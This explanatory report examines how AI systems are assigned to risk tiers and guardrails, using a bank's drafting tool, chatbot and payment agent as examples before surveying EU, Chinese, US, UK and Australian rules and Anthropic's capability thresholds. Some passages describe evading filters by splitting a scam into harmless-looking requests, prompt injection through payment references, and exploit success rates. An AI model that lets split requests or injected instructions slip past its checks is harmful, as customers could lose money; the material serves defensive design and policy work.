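Risk tiers can differ as much between uses of one system as between different systems. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups, gives the example of document-analysis software, which may be high-risk under EU law in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing. Predictive maintenance may likewise be low-risk for factory machines and high-risk for wind turbines. This is a good reason to assign tiers to uses or actions instead of product names.

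Small harms also add up. If B quotes the wrong fee to 1,000 customers and each loses $50, the total is $50,000, slightly more than ten stolen payments of $4,900. The worst single outcome doesn't reflect this total, so the bank should also count the people affected. Canada's guidance suggests reviewing an assessment more often if a system affects many clients.

#### Are guardrails expensive?

Some guardrails cost very little. The cascade described earlier cost $0.30 per 1,000 messages, or $3 a week for B's 10,000 messages. If every guardrail cost that little, the bank could use the strictest ones everywhere and wouldn't need tiers.

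Besides the cost of computing, users lose the harmless work that a safety margin blocks. Human checks are also expensive, because spending three minutes on each of B's messages would take 500 hours of staff time a week. Organisational duties add further costs. A study for the European Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute, estimated that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost a company of 50 people €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product.

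It makes sense to apply the less demanding safeguards to every system and reserve the more demanding ones for higher tiers. Canada does this with its organisational duties. At all four levels, departments must take legal advice, test the system and offer people a way to challenge decisions, while the number of expert reviewers rises with the level.

#### Can people assign tiers reliably?

Much of the evidence on how systems are assigned to risk tiers comes from the EU's AI Act. Legislators set the Act's risk levels "top-down", as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) puts it, and companies classify their own systems. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large industrial company did this classification with an online questionnaire. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine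 of them named the question on whether another EU law required an outside assessment of the product. In the observed group of 11, several people considered how their system might be misused instead of its intended purpose, which often led them to the wrong class. The study measured difficulty and confidence, so it gives no overall error rate.

The appliedAI Institute had five language models vote on the risk class of each product from 628 startups, and two people checked the results. They couldn't classify 69 startups, because the public descriptions lacked detail or because the class depended on where customers would use the product. For the other 559, the models' class matched the final one 89.6% of the time. That figure falls to 80% if the 69 unclassified startups count as failures. Of the 58 errors, 57 put a startup in too strict a class. The reviewers saw the models' answers first, so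 two independent judgments would probably have matched less often.

Two other studies give a rough check on these numbers. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two people and a language model agreed on the risk class of 85% of 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study of the draft law, found that 40% of systems could not be clearly classified as either high-risk or not. That is far more than the 11% of startups left unclassified under the final law, though the samples differ.

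It is harder to establish how often two people agree on a tier. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compared two assessors who scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one point in 96.7%. If people disagree about tiers in the same way, most disagreements will be between neighbouring tiers. A one-tier difference is still serious when only the higher tier requires a person to approve each decision, as with Canada's Levels II and III.

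The result can also depend on who does the assessment. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), more experienced security professionals gave higher risk ratings than less experienced ones, and language models generally gave lower ratings than the experts. A bank that let a junior employee or a chatbot fill in the form might get a lower tier than if an experienced professional had assessed the same system.

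Organisations seem fairly consistent over time in how they classify risk. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the US government's inventories for 2024 and 2025. Of the uses in the riskier class in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 left, while 8 others joined. If the total was exactly 1,000, kappa is about 0.87, much higher than the 0.55 reported earlier for annotators labelling difficult prompts. But agencies may have carried over most of their old labels, and the government changed the test for the riskier class between the two years.

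The departures also point to a problem of incentives, because the agencies that rule on whether a use is high-impact also have to pay for the safeguards. Their rulings may still all be correct. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this phrase could serve as a loophole. She thinks it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision process at all than whether it is the principal basis. FedScoop reports that some agencies removed the high-impact label around an April 2026 deadline to make such uses comply or shut them down. Agencies also ruled that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not.

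Tiers can still be useful with errors like these if the bank has a good rule for doubtful cases. Suppose the higher tier costs an extra $20,000 a year and would prevent $200,000 in losses if the system belongs there. The bank should choose the higher tier whenever the probability that the system belongs there is above 20,000 / 200,000, or 10%. Canada's tool has the opposite rule. A department that doesn't know an answer must select the option with the lowest score, which gives departments a reason not to find out. The bank should also have someone outside the project assign the tier.

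#### Do stricter guardrails reduce the harm?

Strict safeguards can make a more capable model harder to misuse than a less capable one. Anthropic's automated attacker did far worse against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, which is less capable but had looser cyber safeguards. However, an attacker who fails on one model can try another, so a fall in the tasks attackers complete on one model may overstate the fall in actual harm. Likewise, inside the bank, if A and C can both read customer files, strict filters on C may just send a thief to A.

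Stricter settings can also target the wrong harm. Even the strictest hate speech filter would not stop C from making a fraudulent payment. Some safeguards may also exist only on paper. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses that US agencies had deployed lacked some of the required information about risk measures, so the public can't check whether the measures exist.

The bank has to write down which harm each safeguard should reduce, then test the safeguard against that harm. It can't simply turn up every setting for a higher tier.

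### Mixed uses, new tools and split tasks

Someone may ask a general assistant built for writing and everyday questions whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. A tier based on the assistant's intended use would not account for the medical risk. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people often struggled to classify systems with such a broad range of functions. The appliedAI Institute gave each startup the class of its riskiest product. Classifying a general assistant the same way, by its riskiest use, would put requests for birthday poems under the same safeguards as questions about drug doses.

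A better solution is to let the deployment set a minimum tier and let individual requests raise it. A classifier could detect medical questions and send them through stricter checks. If it catches 95% of them, the other 5% stay at the minimum tier. That may be acceptable for an assistant that rarely gets such questions, but a company that sells the same assistant to clinics should put the whole product in the higher tier. The bank has a similar problem with A, which it assessed as a drafting tool. If a manager pastes in four job applications and asks A to rank them, the software is the same, but its output could now harm someone's career.

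A tier can go out of date, for example if the bank gives chatbot B a tool for paying bills a year after launch. Under Canada's rules, departments complete the assessment at the design stage and again before launch, then update it whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also calls for a new assessment after a significant modification.

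The word "significant" leaves a gap because a system can change in small steps, none of which looks dramatic to the team making it. B might first get permission to read balances, then to fill in payment forms, then to submit them. The bank should compare each new version with the one it last assessed, not with last month's. It can also enforce the tier in software by making the payment server reject calls from any system outside the top tier. A developer who adds the payment tool to B will then get an error until someone reassesses the chatbot.

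A harmful task is harder to guard against when a user splits it into separate requests. A fraudster could ask a model how banks confirm a caller's identity, then how a bank's letters usually look, then for a polite letter asking a customer to ring a number. Each request has an innocent explanation, but together they produce a scam. Raising the system's tier won't help much unless its filters check the requests together instead of one message at a time.

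Adding up requests is fairly easy for payments, and the server's daily limit already does it for each customer. If a fraudster takes $49 from each of 100 accounts, the bank also needs a total for each payee. Text has no obvious equivalent of a total, so the filter has to read the whole session and perhaps earlier ones. User tiers can help because a verified account connects requests that an anonymous visitor could spread over many sessions, but they can't connect requests to different companies. A guardrail on one model also gets only part of the evidence if a second model does the rest of the task, as in Trajectory Labs' four exploits.

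### The bank's tiers

The bank's test should be short enough that two employees will usually give the same answer. This one has three tiers, with numbers instead of names so that nobody confuses them with "low", "medium" and "high" severity:

- **Tier 1:** an employee checks everything the system produces before it has any effect.
- **Tier 2:** the system's output reaches customers unchecked, but the system can't change an account or move money.
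- **Tier 3:** the system can change an account or move money without an employee's approval.

A use that affects someone's job, credit or safety goes up at least one tier. If the bank is unsure which tier applies, it chooses the higher one unless the cost rule above clearly favours the lower one.

| System | Worst likely result | Can the bank undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, drafting assistant | An employee misses an error in a letter | Usually, with a correction | 1 |
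| B, public chatbot | A customer relies on wrong information | Often, with an apology and compensation | 2 |
| C, agent | A customer's savings go to a stranger | Often not | 3 |

A belongs in Tier 1 only if employees read its drafts carefully. If they start sending letters after only a glance, A's output effectively reaches customers unchecked, and the bank should move A to Tier 2. Using A to rank job applicants would also move it to a higher tier.

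B is in Tier 2 because it only answers questions. If it began to tell customers whether they qualified for a loan, it would move to a higher tier, even without a payment tool. Being a chatbot doesn't determine its tier. GovExec (2026) reports that US agencies listed chatbot services among both their high-impact and their lower-impact programmes, and the Department of Veterans Affairs included a call-centre voicebot in the high-impact group.

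C's actions carry very different risks, but Tier 1 is too low even for balance lookups, which move no money themselves. A lookup can expose C to an instruction hidden in a payment reference, so lookups need the same Tier 3 protection against prompt injection as payments. The bank can still require approval for fewer of the harmless actions.

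## What the law requires at each tier

The bank chose its own tiers, which may not match the legal categories. System C, a payment agent, is in the bank's top tier, but the EU's AI Act doesn't list payment agents as high-risk. Drafting assistant A would count as high-risk if a manager used it to rank job applicants. For each law, the bank has to work out which of its systems are covered and what kind of rule applies to them. Some rules specify which filter a company must install. Others require a result, such as no sexual images of real people without their consent, and let the company choose the method. Many rules impose only organisational duties.

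### Prohibited uses in the EU

The EU AI Act prohibits a short list of practices, regulates high-risk systems, sets transparency duties for chatbots and generated content, and has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The first prohibitions, which cover practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two more, which apply from December 2, 2026. One covers "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

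The ban treats providers and deployers differently. In the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. The bank could therefore be the provider of system B even though it rents the model. A provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
2. Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

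A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material. A designer who makes holiday posters with a poorly protected image generator does not break it, even if the generator's provider does.

The second case matters most for guardrails, because many general image generators could produce such pictures without safeguards. INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, points out in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the law makes the legality of image generators depend on their safeguards, rather than banning the generators as such.

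The regulation requires a result here but does not require a filter. Its preamble lists "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filtering among the measures that safeguards "could include", along with cleaning of training data, refusal training, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a procedure for handling reports. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. A word list that blocks "undress" but allows a common misspelling would probably fail this test, because misspelling is a foreseeable way around it. A provider is in a better position if a user has to retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, because that is probably a significant technical modification.

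Consent is the hardest part of the rule to build into a filter, because a classifier can detect nudity in a picture but can't tell whether the person agreed to it. A provider can block all realistic intimate images of people who might be identifiable, but this also blocks some lawful images. Under the preamble, a provider that wants to allow the lawful ones should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Some edits are easier to judge. For example, changing the background of an existing intimate picture is outside the ban because it doesn't expose more of anyone's body.

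"Demonstrably" means that the provider needs test results, but the regulation sets no pass mark. If a provider makes 3,000 varied attempts to get a prohibited image and none succeeds, it can claim a failure rate below 0.1% by the 3/*n* rule. If users make 100,000 attempts a month, that rate still allows up to 100 victims. The provider would have to argue that this is a sufficient reduction or show that it has other measures, such as suspending users after repeated attempts.

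Testing whether a system will generate child abuse material poses a legal problem, because any test that gets past the guardrails creates the material. The regulation allows for such red-teaming only where national law recognises a defence for legitimate testing. A provider should get legal advice in each country before its testers start.

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes an earlier parliamentary position that would have exempted systems with "effective safety measures". The final wording seems a little more forgiving. If a new trick gets past a filter, the filter was not effective against it, but the provider may still have taken reasonable and adequate measures, provided it then corrects the weakness.

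The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about how their app stores, search engine and social networks keep people from finding nudification apps. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027, so providers must comply before the guidelines are final.

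*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online that day, with millions of users in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement. Outsiders also couldn't verify the sites' safeguards, which is a more lasting problem. The AI Office can order a company within its remit to provide access to its system and explain it, but a journalist or a victim cannot.

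### High-risk systems, transparency and large models in the EU

The Act's high-risk tier covers safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate, and systems in listed areas, including education, employment and essential services. Credit scoring is on the list, so System B would become high-risk if it assessed whether customers were creditworthy. The list excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a fraud check on C's payments doesn't make C high-risk.

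A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, let a person oversee and stop it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Security measures must cover inputs designed to make the model err, which seem to include prompt injection. These rules don't specifically require a filter, so a bank could meet the security requirement with a classifier, tighter permissions or both, as long as the system is secure enough.

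The European Union has postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems in the listed areas and from August 2, 2028, to systems that are part of regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because of delays to the technical standards, which were supposed to tell providers how to achieve the required results.

A high-risk system that a private company launches before the relevant date is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027, leave its design alone and stay outside the high-risk rules. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would count as significant changes, perhaps including a better guardrail. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

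The amendment also narrowed the rule that places products in the tier. A component that only assists users, improves performance or automates a convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A chatbot that explains a machine's manual probably falls outside the tier, but a system that decides when to cut the machine's power falls within it.

Transparency duties apply to many more systems. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to AI, and deepfakes have needed labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generated content must also carry machine-readable marks, although providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to add them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Commission adopted final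 guidelines on these duties in July, less than two weeks before the duties took effect. System B must tell its visitors that it is a machine. This doesn't prevent bad investment advice, but visitors who know they are talking to a machine may be more careful about following it.

The Act has a separate tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This tier's requirements apply to the developer from which the bank rents its model. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the Code, they define their own risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and use safety measures that withstand attacks, including jailbreaks. Filtering inputs and outputs is again only an example of such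 a measure, along with training the model to refuse and restricting access to vetted users.

The Code also contains organisational duties, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the one on who manages systemic risk. A developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that it is effective. It must also give those responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. This duty should at least make it possible to find out who chose a classifier's threshold.

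### China's common floor

China's national standard for generative AI comes much closer to naming filters. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the process for filing services with the authorities, so ignoring it is risky for a company.

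The main text requires a provider to check what users type with "keywords, classification models, and other means". The provider must also announce that it will take measures such as suspending service if a user repeatedly enters illegal or "unhealthy" material. For models that run on a user's device, output must also be checked with keyword lists or similar technology. These rules specify a filter and leave less choice than the EU's list of examples.

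An appendix gives the numbers:

| Item | Minimum size | Updates | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | Weekly | None |
| Questions that test generated content | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Monthly | At most 5% refused |

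The 31 risks include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The state therefore writes much of the content policy and also specifies the checks. The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each of eight risks under the heading of socialist core values and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500 keywords, and the provider chooses the other 7,500.

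These numbers are less binding than they look. The 90% mark is in the main text, but the keyword list, the question banks and both refusal marks are only in the appendix, which is labelled "for Reference". An earlier Chinese document, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the keyword list and question banks under numbered requirements. CSET thinks it is unclear how enforceable the new standard's stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. A careful provider would still expect to be tested against the appendix, since it describes how to assess a service.

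The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any other processing, so a model that answers 11% of the test questions badly would fail even if the service's filters blocked every one of those answers. The suggested assessment of the input filter is a document review to check that one exists, with no required detection rate. A keyword filter that misses 70% of forbidden requests could therefore pass.

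The small samples limit what passing the tests shows. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions to test generated content, or about 32 per risk if they spread them evenly. Even if a model answered all 32 acceptably, its failure rate for that risk could plausibly be as high as about 9%. Assessors draw at least 300 questions for each refusal test. With 300 questions, a model that wrongly refuses 7% of acceptable questions, and so should fail, has about a one in ten chance of passing.

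Assessors check the 90% requirement once by hand and once with tools such as classifiers, and the model has to pass both checks. Suppose 12% of a model's answers break the rules and a classifier finds four-fifths of them, with no false alarms. The measured violation rate is then 9.6%, so the model appears to meet the 10% limit, an error the manual check can correct.

The Chinese standard's numerical limit on wrongful refusals is valuable, and none of the other rules described here has one. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider can't pass by refusing everything near a sensitive subject. A specialised service may leave questions on subjects it doesn't cover out of this set, but they then belong in the set it should refuse. The appendix would in effect test the bank's topic restriction, because a Chinese version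 of system B would do worse in the assessment if it answered questions on history than if it declined them.

The standard sets the same minimum for every public service, so a poem generator and a loan chatbot face the same thresholds for refusals. It only outlines stricter requirements for higher-risk uses. Services that provide medical information, psychological counselling or financial information, for example, need protection "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario", but the standard gives no stricter numbers for them. Two extra risks, inaccurate and unreliable content, also matter mainly for such services.

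With a minimum standard that applies regardless of tier, nobody has to argue about which tier a system belongs in, and a provider can't avoid the standard by describing its product as low-risk. The standard can still miss the main danger. It doesn't cover System A, because only employees use that system. Systems B and C would both undergo the content tests, but testing C's written replies doesn't show whether C sends money to the wrong person.

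### Companion chatbots in California and New York

Two American states regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate such a relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. A general assistant that people confide in may therefore fall more easily under California's definition than New York's, because California's depends on what the system can do, while New York's depends more on its design.

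Both laws require operators to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, but neither specifies the technology. In New York, the protocol must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what a user writes, and the user must be referred to a crisis service. In California, an operator can't let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes a similar referral. The California operator must also publish the details of its protocol. In practice, operators in both states need something that inspects messages, such as a word list, a classifier or a judge.

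California adds rules for users the operator knows are minors. The chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. New York requires a reminder to users of all ages that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one.

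From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This number will be hard to interpret because a thousand referrals could come from a good detector with many users in distress or from a bad one that flags phrases like "this homework is killing me". It also excludes the messages that the detector missed. Having experts label a sample of conversations would show much more about how well the detector works, but it would seriously intrude on users' privacy.

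The two laws exempt systems that businesses use only for customer service. They therefore don't protect the man who tells system B that he has lost his job and can't see a way out, though the same words to a companion chatbot would trigger a legal duty. The bank chooses to send him to a person. He needs help just as much on a bank's website, but companion chatbots receive such messages far more often, which is probably why legislators began with them.

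### Government systems and frontier developers in the United States

The federal rules for high-impact AI apply to agencies, not to private companies. An agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight with a suitable fail-safe. It must also give people a way to appeal and take account of feedback from users and the public. If the agency can't comply, it must stop using the system or get a waiver. These duties are organisational, and an agency could meet most of them without content filters.

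The fail-safe comes closest to a guardrail in the technical sense. If an agency used a system like C to pay benefits, the fail-safe could be a server that held unusual payments for approval. The rules leave that decision to the agency, which makes sense because the category includes both software for medical devices and software that helps decide who gets a benefit, and no single filter would suit both.

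California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they decide whether their safeguards are sufficient. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

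The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same revenue threshold. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers can already register, will have 72 hours to report an incident, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law requires developers to install a classifier or sets a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Developers largely set their own requirements and are then accountable for meeting them. This exposes broken promises, but it could also reward vagueness, because a company that promises "appropriate safeguards" takes less risk than one that promises to withstand a week of expert attack. Publication at least lets customers and critics compare the promises.

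Renting a frontier model doesn't make the bank a frontier developer under either law. The bank can still read the developer's framework before signing a contract, but it won't learn much about mistaken investment advice from a framework about catastrophic risks.

### School products in Britain and Australia's abandoned guardrails

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026), for example, describes in detail the result that products for schools should achieve. The products should effectively and reliably prevent access to harmful and inappropriate content. Filtering should last for the whole conversation, take context into account, and work across languages, images, common misspellings and different devices. It should also adapt to the user's age and needs and to the level of risk.

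This reads almost like a list of test cases. A supplier could test the system by asking for forbidden content in the first message and again in the fiftieth, in English and in Polish, on a school laptop and on a pupil's phone. The standards don't specify whether to use a classifier or a judge, and they give no error rate, so a school still has to decide how many failures are acceptable.

Some of the standards apply only to products that pupils use, so teachers' tools fall into a lighter tier. Products should also alert staff when a pupil seeks harmful material or discloses something that suggests the pupil is in danger. A filter that only displayed a refusal would not be enough here, just as it would not be for the bank's desperate customer. The 2026 version added standards on mental health, emotional dependence and manipulation, where the harm often builds up over many messages that would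 each pass a filter.

The standards are guidance, not legislation, but schools in England have separate safeguarding duties, including appropriate filtering and monitoring, and can refuse to buy a product that falls short. For a small supplier that sells only to schools, a refusal could matter more than a fine.

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed a broader approach, with ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. A system could count as high-risk because of the harm its use might do to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or because it was a highly capable general-purpose model whose risks nobody could fully foresee. The guardrails were duties on organisations, including risk management, testing, human control, information for users, a way to challenge outcomes, record-keeping, and an assessment of whether the organisation complied.

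In December 2025 the Australian government's National AI Plan dropped the proposal for separate mandatory guardrails. It relied instead on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to study risks and advise regulators. An Australian bank must still obey consumer protection, privacy and financial services law, so it can be liable for misleading advice from a chatbot. But no general law sets risk tiers for AI systems such as A, B and C, or requires the bank to test C before launch on the ground that it is high-risk AI.

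### Should a rule name a filter or a result?

The best argument for requiring a specific filter is that an inspector can check it. Counting 10,000 keywords takes minutes, and a company knows before launch whether it has complied. A small firm doesn't need a research team to decide what counts as "reasonable and adequate". The rule also applies before anyone is hurt, whereas a regulator who judges results may learn of a bad one only from a victim.

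However, the inspector checks the length of the keyword list, which doesn't show how well it works. A company can reach the required length with 10,000 obscure words and miss most forbidden requests, or reach it by banning ordinary words and annoy its customers. A rule can also keep an old method in use. Keyword lists were a sensible minimum when classifiers were slow and expensive, but a company that has to update its list every week may have less time for a probe or a judge that works better.

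A rule that specifies a result rather than a method lets the provider change its method when attackers change theirs, and an ineffective filter doesn't count as compliance. The EU's ban on nudification has this advantage. If the law had required a word filter, a provider could have installed one and kept producing the pictures by letting users upload a photograph and press a button, without typing anything.

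It is uncertain what "reliably prevent" requires. It can't reasonably mean that no prohibited picture ever appears, because nobody can promise that for a rule that depends on meaning and consent. The regulation doesn't give an acceptable failure rate, so a court may have to decide after the harm has happened. Measuring results also takes many tests. To show a failure rate below 0.1% separately for each of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard, a provider would need 3,000 tests without a failure for each risk, or 93,000 in total.

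The EU planned to reduce this uncertainty by specifying the required results in law and the methods in technical standards. A company that followed an approved standard could presume it complied, and one with a better method could use that instead. This is a good design, but it is vulnerable to delay. When the standards were late, the EU also postponed the legal duties for high-risk systems.

For language and images, it is probably better for rules to require a result and include a published way to test it. The test should include attempted attacks and limit wrongful refusals. The Chinese standard sets a limit on wrongful refusals in its appendix, but it measures the model instead of the whole service. The British school standards describe the whole service better but lack numbers. A regulator could combine the two approaches by testing complete products with questions that the companies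 haven't seen.

It makes more sense for a law to name the mechanism when a simple mechanism enforces the rule exactly. For example, a law could require a bank to send its agent's payments through a server that enforces the customer's daily limit, and an inspector could check this by trying to exceed the limit by every route. It would be odd to accept a language model that stays under the limit 99.9% of the time when a server can enforce it every time.

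Regulators also differ in what they can test. An authority with few technical staff might reasonably start by requiring a named minimum and move to requiring results once it can measure them. It should make clear that meeting the minimum is not a defence if the service keeps causing harm.

| Rule | What falls under it | Filter or result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification and child abuse material ban | Systems meant to make the material, or that foreseeably do so without adequate safeguards; use for that purpose | Result, with filters as examples | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
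| EU high-risk duties | Listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; safety components of regulated products | Results and organisational duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes and generated content | Result: disclosure, labels and marks | Apply since August 2026, with extra time for marks on older systems |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Result, with filters as examples | Voluntary way to comply with binding duties |
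| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Generative AI services for the public | Input filter, plus a numerical result for the model | Recommended standard, in effect since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 and New York's companion law | Companion chatbots, but not customer service | A job: respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | Both in force |
| US federal high-impact rules | Agencies' AI that is the principal basis for significant decisions or actions | Organisational duties, including a fail-safe | In force for agencies |
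| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Neither: publish a framework and report incidents | California in force; New York from January 1, 2027 |
| UK school product standards | Generative AI products for schools, with more for pupils' products | Result, with detailed features for the filter | Guidance |
| Australia's proposed guardrails | High-risk uses and highly capable general-purpose models | Organisational duties | Dropped in December 2025 |

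## What frontier developers require by capability and user

Because SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice let frontier developers set most of their own requirements, a model's safeguards depend heavily on who built it. A bank that rents a frontier model also gets the developer's filters, which it usually can't switch off.

### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, each of which triggers safeguards. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

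Anthropic tests for these abilities before a release. Many of the tests use a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. The most worrying result for the model behind Fable 5 came from an exercise on crop disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs that had one. Six pairs are too few to establish how much the specialists' knowledge still mattered, but the model probably supplied much of that knowledge.

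Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how these findings affect the company's risk assessment. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which meant real-time classifiers, controls on who could be exempt from them, a bug bounty and protection against theft of the weights. It decided the model fell short of CB-2 but found this much less clear than for earlier models, and it still blocked advanced biology.

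Anthropic made a similar choice in cybersecurity, where it has two tiers. A Tier 1 model can help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations alone and invent new methods. Anthropic puts the models behind both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in Tier 1, though it says the newer one is getting closer to Tier 2. It still added blocks that Tier 1 alone did not require.

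The thresholds therefore set a minimum. If Anthropic had waited for a model to cross CB-2 before broadening its safeguards, it could have released Fable 5 with only the narrow weapons filter of its earlier models.

### Rules that a developer can rewrite

These safeguards are mandatory for users, since a member of the public can't turn off Fable's cyber filter. They are less binding on the developer, which can change its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two that the company had updated since its previous report, one for automating AI research and one for developing new chemical and biological weapons.

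Revising a threshold can improve it. Anthropic had earlier reworded a threshold for AI systems that might act against their developer's wishes, and it believed the new wording covered several past models. But a company also has a reason to move a threshold that its next model is about to cross. Readers can check whether a revision loosens the requirements by applying both wordings to the same model and comparing the safeguards each would require.

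Developers can get into legal trouble for breaking some of these promises. Anthropic's cyber tiers, for example, are in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code.

### One model with two names

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have identical weights but different filters. Fable is available to everyone and has filters on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for vetted users, and Anthropic relaxes the filters that obstruct each user's work. For example, a life scientist using Mythos gets looser biology filters but keeps the cybersecurity filters.

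The filters greatly limit what a user can do. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards turned known crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answers Fable 5's flagged cyber requests. In another exploit test, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, so a user could get some preliminary work from Fable 5 before Opus 4.8 took over.

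Since October 2026, Anthropic has divided its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access. The table compares what each level allows with what anyone can do on Fable.

| Access | Cyber work allowed | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Benign work and some low-risk dual use | Anyone |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Also finding flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs | Anyone |
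| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Vetted organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, offensive tools, exploit development | Vetted organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques | Vetted organisations, up to 25 users |

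Red Team Access allows most uses in the high-risk dual use category, one of Anthropic's four cyber categories. It probably also allows some work in the prohibited category, since a team that imitates real attackers has to practise evading detection. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference at every access level, along with any request that states a malicious purpose.

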